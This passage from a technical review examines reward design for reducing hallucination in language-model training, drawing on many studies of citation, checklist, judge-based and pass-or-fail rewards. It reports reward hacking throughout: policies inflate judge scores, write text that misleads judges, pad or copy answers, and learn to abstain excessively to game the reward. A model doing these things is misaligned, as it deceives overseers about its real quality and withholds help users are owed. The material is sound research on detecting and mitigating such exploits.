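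Goyal attributes the drift to a reward that checks whether papers exist but ignores whether they are relevant. This probably explains the general habit, but the cannabidiol question was also the one on which the reward fell most after training, so the famous papers did not raise the reward there. The policy seems to have learned a habit that raises the reward on average and applied it to a question where it didn't help.

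The model could also have exploited the −1 penalty for citing nothing. Goyal included it so that the model couldn't avoid penalties by leaving out its references. But the average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, so an answer without references would have scored higher than a typical answer with them. If we ignore the small penalty for uncited sentences, citing earns a higher reward than not citing only when more than a third of the references are real, and even after training fewer than a quarter were. The model kept citing about as much as before, probably because it rarely if ever wrote an answer without references, and GRPO can reinforce only what the policy already produces.

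A designer could close the relevance gap by requiring each source to support the sentence that cites it. A model can meet that requirement most easily by copying the source. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) treats this as a form of reward hacking in systems that answer from retrieved documents. It cites earlier research on AI search engines in which more precise citations were correlated with more copying and with answers that users found less useful. The paper also tests each sentence against the question without the source, to exclude trivially true statements.

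### Rewarding a checklist of known facts

FactGRPO's detail term gives every supported claim the same credit, however trivial. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) objects that such a count doesn't separate central from peripheral information, and proposes a list of required content for each question. Content outside the list, such as a digression into immigration law, earns no credit, but someone has to decide what each list includes.

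*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes KLCF, a method from Baidu that builds the checklist from the model's own knowledge. Before training, the model answers each question eight times. Other models extract the claims, check them against Wikipedia, and drop duplicates and unimportant facts. For a 14-billion-parameter model, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims per question to a checklist of 11.

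The three factual scores in KLCF's reward are

- recall, the share of checklist facts that the answer states correctly
- checklist precision, the share stated correctly among those that the answer either states or contradicts
- truthfulness, the average score that a trained model gives to all the claims in the answer, without searching for evidence

The table shows the effect of different weights for Qwen2.5-14B. The first two result columns come from LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles. LongWiki recall is the number of supported claims divided by 32, capped at 1, so it measures detail instead of checklist coverage. The win rates are against the untrained model.

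| Weights (recall, checklist precision, truthfulness) | LongWiki precision (%) | LongWiki recall (%) | LongFact win rate (%) | Factory-Hard win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.5 | 66.1 | | |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 42.4 | 67.8 | 95.0 | 81.5 |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 (chosen) | 55.2 | 68.1 | 94.6 | 65.5 |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 67.9 | 43.4 | 49.2 | 22.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 72.4 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 15.3 |

Rewarding truthfulness alone produces the familiar result of high precision and much less detail. Rewarding the checklist alone leaves precision slightly below its starting level, because that reward doesn't penalize errors about facts that aren't on the list. Training with the chosen weights improves precision by almost 12 points without reducing detail.

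The Baidu team also compared KLCF with a reward for precision and the number of claims, starting both from the same fine-tuned model. KLCF had higher precision on LongWiki (59.7% against 56.8%), higher recall (66.3% against 61.6%) and a higher win rate on LongFact (79.3% against 70.3%). With precision as the only factual reward, recall was 47.2% and the win rate was 29.6%. Rewarding the number of claims therefore recovered most of the lost recall and win rate, and the checklist added a moderate improvement.

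A fact that the model didn't state in any of its eight answers can't be on the list, however important it is. The team accepts this limit because the method is meant to bring out what the model already knows, not to teach it new facts. The very high win rates also need some caution, because answers grew from about 100 tokens to 700 during training and the judge was instructed to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favors longer ones. The length penalty began only at 850 tokens.

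### Coverage without precision

Without a penalty for unnecessary text, a checklist reward can produce bloated answers. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions, each with a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. The reward was the weighted share of the list the answer covered. Coverage rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but the answers became almost four times as long. The share of sentences that were both correct and necessary fell from 46.6% to 25.5%, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's only 3.1% of the time.

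KLCF's version with only the checklist scores won 95% of its comparisons on LongFact, so the two results look contradictory. Besides the length penalty, KLCF had an easier opponent, a model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. The judges also used different criteria, which in the medical study included conciseness and relevance as well as completeness.

Adding "necessary" and "factually correct" to the list as two more items barely helped, raising the win rate to 4.3%. A policy can fail both items and still get full credit for the others. Ryu and colleagues therefore built a separate precision score called FORK. Each item on the list has one unit of credit, split equally among the sentences that address it, so if four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter. A sentence counts toward precision only if it is correct and its total credit passes a threshold, so repetition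 and digressions both lower the score. The reward is the F1 of this precision and the coverage of the list.

With FORK, coverage was 32.5%, precision 53.2% and the win rate 68.0%, and answers were about 45% longer than the untrained model's. When the researchers averaged precision and coverage instead of using F1, precision rose to 55.3% but coverage fell to 26.2%, because the policy could make up for missing content with cleaner sentences.

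FORK still depends on the list to determine what is necessary. If the list's writers didn't think of a warning that would help a patient, a correct sentence giving that warning earns no credit and lowers the answer's precision.

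## How models exploit a weak evaluator

A reward can cover every quality that matters and still fail because the evaluator misjudges the outputs. FactGRPO's relevance term, for example, targets the right quality but relies on a judge model with 8 billion parameters to pick the winning answer. Superficial features of a text can bias such judges, and training makes the outputs they overrate more common. An evaluator is weak if its errors are large or predictable enough for a policy to exploit.

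### Why high scores contain more error

Suppose that an output's score is its true quality plus an error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. Outputs with high scores tend to be good, but they also tend to have errors in their favor. Let v be the variance of the error divided by the variance of true quality. On average, selecting for high scores gives

true gain = measured gain / (1 + v)

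If v is 1, half of the measured gain is real, and if v is 4, only a fifth is. The table shows the gains, in standard deviations of true quality, when an evaluator picks the best of 16 outputs.

| v | Measured gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect evaluator) | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 0.79 |

The worst evaluator reports the largest gain, so a steep rise in the reward is not evidence that training is working.

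Unlike picking the best output, training a policy depends on errors it can learn. If a judge's errors are random and unrelated to the text, the policy can't learn them, because each new output gets a new error. Such errors mostly slow training down. The errors that do lasting harm depend on a property of the text that the policy can reproduce.

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy already produces outputs that trigger it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), researchers built a judge that accepted every mathematics answer without a boxed final result. One policy began to exploit this flaw at step 150, after about 300 accepted samples. Another, which the researchers had not seeded with unboxed answers, wrote only 5 of them in 76,800 samples and never learned the exploit.

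### How true quality rises and then falls

With independent normal errors, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls, whereas Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that in practice it does fall. They studied reward models, which normally learn from human comparisons. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a policy on a proxy's scores and used the gold model to measure the policy's true quality.

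The gold score rose at first and then declined while the proxy's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks when log d equals α/β − 1. By the time d is 2.7 times as large as at the peak, which is about 7.4 times the KL divergence, the whole gain has gone.

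Larger proxies had a smaller β and nearly the same α, so the peak was later and higher. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one gained less.

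Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to outputs unlike the proxy's training data. If longer answers are better throughout that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It only kept the policy from moving further, much as ending the run early would. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later work found the same rise and fall in direct preference methods, which use no separate reward model.

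### Training against a language-model judge

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a similar test with prompted judges. Small Qwen2.5 policies were trained on school mathematics problems and rewarded by a judge that saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for the policy with 0.5 billion parameters. The AUROC measures how well the judge separated correct from wrong solutions before training. The third column gives the share of wrong training solutions that the judge accepted before training and in steps 101 to 150. The last column gives accuracy on 200 test problems before training and at step 150.

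| Judge | AUROC | Wrong solutions accepted | Policy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Llama-3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The judges stayed the same during training, but their error rates on the policy's outputs rose two- to threefold or more, so correcting for judge error with rates measured before training would badly overstate the result. Even the best judge ended up accepting almost half of the wrong solutions. In one wrong solution, from a larger policy, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge scored it 0.82 out of 1.

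Unlike Gao's policies, these policies did not clearly improve before they got worse. The judge is only part of the cause, because rewarding the small policy for known correct answers didn't cause a collapse but didn't produce a detectable gain either. When Wang rewarded a policy with 1.5 billion parameters for correct answers, it gained 5.4 points, while no judge raised its average accuracy by more than 3.7 points at any stage.

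Wang found that a judge's accuracy predicted how thoroughly a policy exploited it better than the capability gap between them did, although researchers often assume that the danger depends on that gap. More accurate judges tended to be exploited less, with a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings. However, nearly all the judges were at least as large as the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about much weaker judges. It does suggest that a policy can exploit a judge roughly as capable as itself, like the one in LLM-CAS.

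### A judge that looks accurate before training

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a judge's agreement with a trusted judge before training was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. The team, mostly at Meta, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the trusted, or gold, judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its 0-to-9 ratings of general responses. Some of these smaller judges gave only a rating, while others reasoned in writing first. The team then trained policies on each judge's ratings for up to 1,200 steps. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, and is multiplied by 100.

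| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's ratings of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, rating only | 87.8 | rise, then fall |
| 14B, rating only, with the gold judge's criteria for each prompt | 89.7 | rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 86.0 | rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 85.9 | keep rising |
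| 8B, reasoning learned from the gold judge's examples | 89.3 | keep rising |

The 4B judge agreed slightly less with the gold judge than the first 14B judge did, but only training with the 4B judge produced policies that the gold judge rated highly. Among the judges that gave only a rating, larger ones delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

The outputs show that the apparent success in the last two rows is misleading. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained on the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked and wrote text that misled the judge. The team inspected more than 100 responses and found the same strategy in all of them. Rewriting the gold judge's instructions to target the strategy did not help. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the creative writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, and scored 89.6% on that part, ahead of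 Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, so they probably learned its errors too. A strategy that fooled the small judge also fooled the large gold judge. A stronger judge can therefore miss an exploit if it makes the same errors as the judge used in training.

### Why averaging judges has a limit

If four judges make independent errors of equal size, averaging their scores divides the variance of the error by four. When the errors are correlated, the average cancels less. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

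effective judges = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

where J is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. In a test with several families of reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. The next table applies this to a judge with v at 4.

| Panel | v | Share of measured gain that is real |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 4 | 20% |
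| Four judges, independent errors | 1 | 50% |
| Four judges, correlation of 0.56 | 2.7 | 27% |
| Any number of judges, correlation of 0.56 | at least 2.2 | at most 31% |

A large enough panel of judges would be nearly perfect if their errors were independent, but when their errors are correlated, adding judges beyond the first four helps very little. The estimate of 1.5 may be too low, because the study measured errors against another model's scores, and any noise in those scores looks like an error that all four judges share.

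Developers can't detect an error that all the judges share by measuring how much the judges disagree. If every judge gives two extra points to a certain kind of answer, the scores are the same as if those answers really were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the two cases can't be distinguished from the scores alone, so a developer needs outside evidence, such as human labels or known answers.

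They also measured how much averaging judges' scores helps in practice. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was correct for 44 problems. The best single judge picked a correct answer for 9 problems, and the plain average of a panel of five judges picked one for 12, but this difference could be due to chance. The panel's picks were correct 2.8 percentage points more often than those of the average single judge, and its scores overstated quality less. No more sophisticated way of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average.

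*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) had earlier found that ensembles help in a setup like Gao's, but they don't solve the problem in long training runs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on school mathematics, using the model's own estimate of the probability that its answer was correct as the reward. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost matching training on known answers. The model did much better early in training than Wang's policies, perhaps because it had not yet been fine-tuned on worked solutions and had more unused ability. With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. Averaging the model's estimate with those of three other models made the reward smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy had found empty forms of argument that most of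 the four evaluators accepted.

### Scores that peak at different points

Each score in a composite reward may stop being useful at a different point. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* by training GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One score measured overlap with a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the right intent, such as asking a question. They estimated true quality by averaging several other automatic measures of quality and diversity.

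When the team trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. They fitted a surface to the results to find the best combination of the two scores. This combination differed from the two separate peaks because the scores are correlated, so raising one also moves the other. A designer who finds the useful limit of a relevance score by training on relevance alone may therefore set the wrong limit for a reward that also includes hallucination and fluency.

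The team's remedy is to give each score a target instead of a fixed weight. The policy stays as close as possible to the starting model while bringing every score to its target. In outline, each weight changes during training:

new weight = old weight + step size × (target − current score)

If the target for relevance is 0.7 and the current score is 0.5, the weight on relevance grows. Once the score passes 0.7, the weight shrinks, and in the most successful version it can become negative, so that training pushes the score back down. Goodfire's adjustable penalty on retractions works similarly.

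This version ended with higher quality than fixed weights when each method got the same number of tuning runs. It also remained more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results, as did targets from the separate peaks.

Moskovitz and colleagues found the targets either by measuring true quality during ten earlier runs or by adjusting the targets during one longer run, which also requires repeated measurements of quality. They tested the method with two scores on one small model, without human ratings. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) later applied the method to a learned reward model, but with only one score, so it doesn't test the method on a composite reward.

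### Stopping early, known answers and critics

Stopping training at the peak would avoid most of the damage in these experiments, but the reward doesn't show where the peak is. Finding it requires trusted labels for outputs from successive checkpoints, which for hallucination means paying people to check claims at each checkpoint.

For a small share of the training prompts, Rentschler and Roberts showed the evaluator the correct answer before asking whether the policy's answer was right. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when they did this for 10% of prompts, but slipped slightly when they did it for only 1%.

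So few prompts with known answers may have been enough because the reward is the logarithm of the evaluator's probability that an answer is correct. On an ordinary prompt, making an answer more persuasive, so that its probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, adds only about 0.1 to the reward. On a prompt with a known answer, a wrong response given a probability of 0.01 gets a reward of −4.6. A few such prompts can therefore outweigh many small gains from persuasion. The equivalent for hallucination would be a set of prompts whose relevant facts people had already verified, although long answers would contain many claims that no such set covers.

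Another defence is to help the judge evaluate solutions without giving it the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model also learned to act as a critic that argued against each solution before the judge decided. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's. The table gives the highest accuracy on new problems.

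| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with known answers. More usefully, accuracy with the critic stayed near its peak for many steps, whereas with the judge alone it declined as the policy learned to exploit the judge. A developer without labels would have had no way to know when to stop the judge-only run.

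Training the model as a critic gives it a second way to exploit the judge. In early trials the critic soon won on almost every prompt, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words. They think the critic would exploit the judge without such limits. But the limits also prevent it from explaining complicated errors, which could matter for a long answer with many claims.

### Penalties for known exploits

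Once developers know how a policy exploits a reward, they can add a penalty for that behavior. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, did this for multiple-choice medical questions. Models were supposed to reason in a marked section and then answer, but they sometimes gave the answer with no real reasoning or wrote their reasoning outside the section. The reward became

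reward = correctness − 0.5 × penalty for a missing argument − 0.3 × penalty for text before the marked section

The correctness score was 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer, and −1 if the format was wrong too. The values were fixed partly because a graded score was expected to be easier to exploit. To detect reasoning that contained no argument, a program measured how similar it was to a list of phrases that only announce an answer.

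The team trained two small models on 1,000 exam questions. The table compares versions fine-tuned with and without the penalties, on 200 questions from the same exam and 200 from a different health test.

| Model and test | Accuracy | Rate of the two exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam | 34% → 40% | 23% → 5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, different test | 19% → 19% | 45% → 20% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, same exam | 41% → 42% | 11% → 6% |
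| Llama-3.2-3B, different test | 20% → 15% | 32% → 36% |

Qwen clearly improved. Llama's exploit rate fell on the familiar exam, but the original Llama's rate, before any fine-tuning, was only 3%. On the different test, Llama did slightly worse on both measures, although with 200 questions, differences that small could be due to chance.

The detectors that supplied the penalties also measured the exploit rates, so a model that learned to announce its answer in words unlike those on the list would avoid the penalty and appear to have stopped. As a partial check, fifteen people compared responses in 150 cases and preferred the penalized Llama to the original more than five times as often as the reverse. But the original had not been fine-tuned to use the required format, so the survey doesn't show how much the penalties contributed.

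Penalties like these can only target exploits that someone has already noticed. A developer might add a penalty for repeated claims or vague replies to a composite reward for hallucination, but would then have to read new outputs to see what other exploits had replaced them.

### Refreshing the evaluator

Developers can also retrain the evaluator on the policy's latest outputs, so that it learns to reject whatever the policy has begun to exploit. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the same distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each,

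gold score = d × (α − β log d + β log k)

At the distance d where a single reward model would reach its peak, the gold score is βd. Introducing a new reward model halfway would add 0.69βd, a 69% increase. With four stages, the gold score would be 139% higher than with a single reward model. These figures are probably optimistic, since the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first, and the formula stops working over short distances. Refreshing the reward model also doesn't reduce the loss from ordinary random error, which Gao and colleagues associate with α.

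*Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer interfaces, describes WebRL, a system that for this reason trains its reward model on the current policy's behavior. The survey still lists keeping a judge reliable through long training as an open problem. New outputs also need new labels. Having people check the claims is expensive, and an evaluator trained on a larger model's labels can inherit that model's blind spots, as Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges probably did.

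## Whether one pass-or-fail score does better than a composite

A policy trained on a composite reward can make up for a lower score on one measure with a higher score on another, and it can exploit small errors in any score that gives partial credit. Chen, Asai and colleagues propose a simpler reward, Binary RAR (for retrieval-augmented reward). The reward is 1 if a verifier finds no contradiction between the whole response and a set of retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. It has no terms for relevance, detail or fluency. The starting model already has those qualities, and the KL penalty is meant to preserve them.

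### How the verifier scores an answer

The team took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and kept those that call for checkable facts. Before training, they searched Google for each prompt and stored up to ten web pages, dropping prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. During training, a keyword search picks eight passages of up to 512 tokens from these pages. Qwen3-32B takes the passages, the prompt and the response as input and outputs a verdict in one call, while VeriScore needs dozens.

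Under its instructions, the verifier should not count an omission as an error and should pass any statement the documents don't mention. An invented detail therefore passes if the eight passages don't cover it. This gap could be large, because outright contradictions were rare when people checked claims against search results for VeriScore. Stored web pages contain more than search snippets, so the verifier probably catches more errors than that check suggests. The leniency also protects true but obscure claims, which VeriScore tends to penalize.

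### Why partial credit can mislead training

Suppose the policy writes four biographies of ten claims each. The table gives their rewards, with GRPO advantages in brackets.

| Biography | Share of claims supported | Pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, one false claim | 0.9 (+0.53) | 0 (−1) |
| Specific, all true, two claims that no search result confirms | 0.8 (0) | 1 (+1) |
| Generic, all true | 1.0 (+1.07) | 1 (+1) |
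| Five false claims | 0.5 (−1.60) | 0 (−1) |

The continuous score reinforces the biography with a false claim but not the specific, accurate one. Over many groups, it would push the policy toward generic statements. The binary score treats the two accurate biographies alike, but it gives an answer with one false claim the same score as an answer with five. It is also more sensitive to a single mistake by the verifier. If the verifier wrongly rejects one claim in an accurate answer with 20 claims, the share of supported claims falls by 0.05, but the answer loses the whole binary reward.

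The team also proves that training on the binary reward makes responses with errors less likely while leaving the distribution of error-free responses unchanged. This follows from a known formula for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × e^(reward / β)

A pass-or-fail score gives every passing answer the same reward, so training multiplies the probability of each by the same factor. If the starting model writes a detailed passing answer twice as often as a terse one, the ideal trained policy does too.

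If the evaluator made no mistakes, a continuous score would lead to almost the same policy as a binary one. At a β of 0.001, the formula favors an answer with a precision of 1 over one with a precision of 0.95 by a factor of e^50, so nearly all the probability goes to perfect answers, again in their original proportions. The two rewards differ because real evaluators give different scores to equally accurate answers, like the two true biographies in the table, so the case for a binary score is largely about noise and bias in the evaluator.

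Partial credit can slow training even when the evaluator is accurate. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze a simplified policy in which an output gains ground at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (here, its reward minus the average). In one of their simulations, the best output gets a reward of 1, a mediocre one gets 0.8 and all others get −1. If the starting probabilities are 1%, 20% and 79%, the average reward is −0.62, so the mediocre output gains at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best one at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy settles on the mediocre output and can stay there for a very long time. If the mediocre output got −1, only the best one would gain.

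Shang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model sometimes learned only that one if it got half credit for each, but learned both with a binary reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In another case the result was reversed, and the model learned both constraints quickly with partial credit but failed to with the binary reward. Long factual answers resemble the first case in one respect, because an answer with one error in twenty claims is usually far more common than a perfect one.

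### What a pass-or-fail score loses

If all four biographies instead contain an error and have precisions of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, the continuous score gives advantages of +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. The binary rewards are all 0, so their advantages are also 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

How often a group gives no training signal depends on the pass rate. Chen, Asai and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt. If each has a 5% chance of passing, 66% of groups contain no pass, and at 20% the figure is 17%. Groups in which every response passes also give no signal, and at a pass rate of 90% these make up 43% of groups. When only one of the eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so a rare success counts heavily. *SEVA* (2026), which trains a model to check whether sources support claims, therefore overstates the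 problem when it describes the advantages as vanishing if most outputs score 0.

A binary reward can still do much worse in practice. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a binary reward with one that also ranks failed programs by how many proof obligations they meet. The two were close on repairing annotations, at 75.2% for the binary reward and 76.7% for the graded one, but on writing code the binary reward reached 71.0% and the graded one 93.5%. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) also argue that all-or-nothing scores limit learning, and they add a reward model's continuous scores to a binary check. But a program verifier can give exact partial credit, while partial credit for factuality depends on the kind of evaluator that Chen, Asai and colleagues distrust.

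A third kind of group shows the bias toward short answers. Two of the outputs are long biographies with 20 claims each, of which one is false in the first and three are false in the second. The other two are a three-sentence answer with no errors and a statement that the model knows little about the person. The binary rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training discourages the biography with 19 true claims and reinforces the statement of limited knowledge as much as the short answer.

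The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it describes a policy that can single out its own error-free answers. A model that is unsure of a birth date can't tell whether its answer is correct, but it can learn to leave dates out. Training relies on the KL penalty to prevent such habits, and the penalty is weak. If the starting model refuses once in a thousand attempts, making refusal nearly certain incurs a penalty of β × log(1000), which is 0.007 at a β of 0.001 and 0.021 at 0.003. On a prompt where ordinary answers pass 99% of the time, refusing adds 0.01 to the average reward, so only the larger β prevents it. Where ordinary answers pass only half the time, refusing adds 0.5, and neither value of β prevents it.

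The team's ablation fits this. With β at 0.001, the policy produced very short, uninformative answers, and raising β to 0.003 kept them informative. The team used 0.001 for the larger of its two models in the main experiments, so the safe β presumably differs between models.

### What Binary RAR achieved

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. The long-answer column is the average share of unsupported claims in biographies and in descriptions of other real-world subjects. The short-answer column is the share of wrong answers on PopQA (facts about people, places and works) and GPQA (graduate-level science). AlpacaEval is a win rate on general requests, judged by GPT-4.1 and adjusted for length.

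| Training | Long answers | Short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| DPO on answers ranked by VeriScore | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning on VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

Binary RAR cut hallucination in long answers by 39%, compared with 34% for VeriScore and 14% for DPO. Binary RAR and VeriScore differed more in their effect on general quality. The AlpacaEval win rate fell by about 1.5% with Binary RAR and by 23% with VeriScore, even though the team had stopped the VeriScore run after 1,000 steps, half the usual length, to limit such damage. On Qwen3-4B, VeriScore lowered the win rate by only 3.3 points, from 41.7 to 38.4, but left more hallucination in long answers than Binary RAR did (46.9% against 37.7%).

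However, the VeriScore reward in this comparison was the percentage of supported claims, and the team describes no terms for detail or relevance. The policy exploited it with irrelevant facts and trivially true statements, which those terms are meant to prevent. The experiment therefore shows that Binary RAR beats a continuous precision score, but it doesn't test a full composite.

Three further ablations help explain the result. Converting VeriScore to pass or fail with a threshold of 0.5 still reduced general quality, so a binary score is not enough by itself, although that threshold accepts an answer with half its claims unsupported. Rewarding the share of claims that the documents don't contradict led to less relevant answers. In the third ablation, the same verifier rated each response from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to write in styles that the verifier scored highly. This is the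 closest test of binary against graded scoring, but the scale measured the verifier's confidence that the response contained an error, not the number of errors, so differences near the top may have been mostly noise.

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The policy made about 16 fewer wrong claims per biography but still made about five, although one might expect a reward that requires an answer with no errors to eliminate them.

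### Paying for "I don't know"

For short questions, Binary RAR gives 1 for a right answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. The published rates for Qwen3-8B imply this breakdown, in percent:

| | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.4 | 18.0 | 48.8 | 44.2 |
| Wrong | 71.2 | 26.8 | 50.0 | 28.3 |
| Abstained | 8.4 | 55.2 | 1.2 | 27.5 |

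After training, the model gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones. When required to answer, it was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the facts. But the reward never favors answering, because abstaining always earns 1, while an answer with a 90% chance of being right earns 0.9 on average. Only the KL penalty and the limited length of training keep the model from abstaining on everything.

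Wang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi instead give refusals an explicit reward. Their short-answer reward is 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a bad format. Answering therefore earns more on average than refusing whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. After training, Qwen3-4B refused about 26% of TriviaQA questions and 85% of those in SimpleQA, a much harder set on which it was right only 2.7% of the time before training. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9% and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. Some of that rise may come from training on TriviaQA's own training questions.

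The refusals depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, half the training prompts told the model to admit when it didn't know. When the test prompts left out that instruction, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

For long answers, the same team removed the KL penalty and used the all-claims-supported score described earlier, with its small penalties for bad format and thin content. On biographies, Qwen3-4B's supported claims rose from about 4.8 to 6.1. On LongFact, where the model could already answer most questions correctly, supported claims fell from about 20 to 14, while unsupported ones fell from 2.3 to 0.4. It is thus easy to cut unsupported claims without losing supported ones in biographies of people the model has learned little about, and Binary RAR's result of 8.8 against 8.6 comes from biographies.

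Wang and colleagues also replaced the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. This continuous score gave slightly better accuracy per claim but little advantage for whole answers.

### Comparisons with detail and relevance included

*Only Say What You Know* retrained four models with Binary RAR and with a continuous reward that adds detail and relevance terms to precision, as FactGRPO does. The table gives VeriScore F1, averaged over five long-answer benchmarks.

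| Model | Untrained | Continuous composite | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.60 | 59.93 | 59.73 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.63 | 65.16 | 65.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.49 | 69.15 | 68.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.51 | 67.95 | 68.10 |

Each reward scores higher in two comparisons, always by less than 0.7 points. F1 combines precision with the number of supported claims, so we can't tell from it whether either reward made answers less relevant. The composite may not have controlled relevance well anyway. In the reproduction by *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, about two-fifths of long responses contained filler claims, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the number of filler claims.

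The table also casts some doubt on how well Binary RAR's original gains transfer. If precision on biographies doubles while the number of correct claims stays the same, F1 must rise substantially, but in *Only Say What You Know*, Qwen3-8B's score on biographies rose only from 39.90 to 40.05. The two studies used different training prompts and checkers, which may explain part of the difference.

The paper's own method did better than both the binary and composite rewards by 3 to 4 points on every model in the table, a gain several times larger than any difference between the two rewards. The method uses VeriScore to label each step of a model's reasoning as reliable or unreliable, and GPT-5 rewrites the answer to remove whatever came from unreliable steps. The model then learns from these supervised examples, instead of from a reward, to produce both the labels and the shortened answer.

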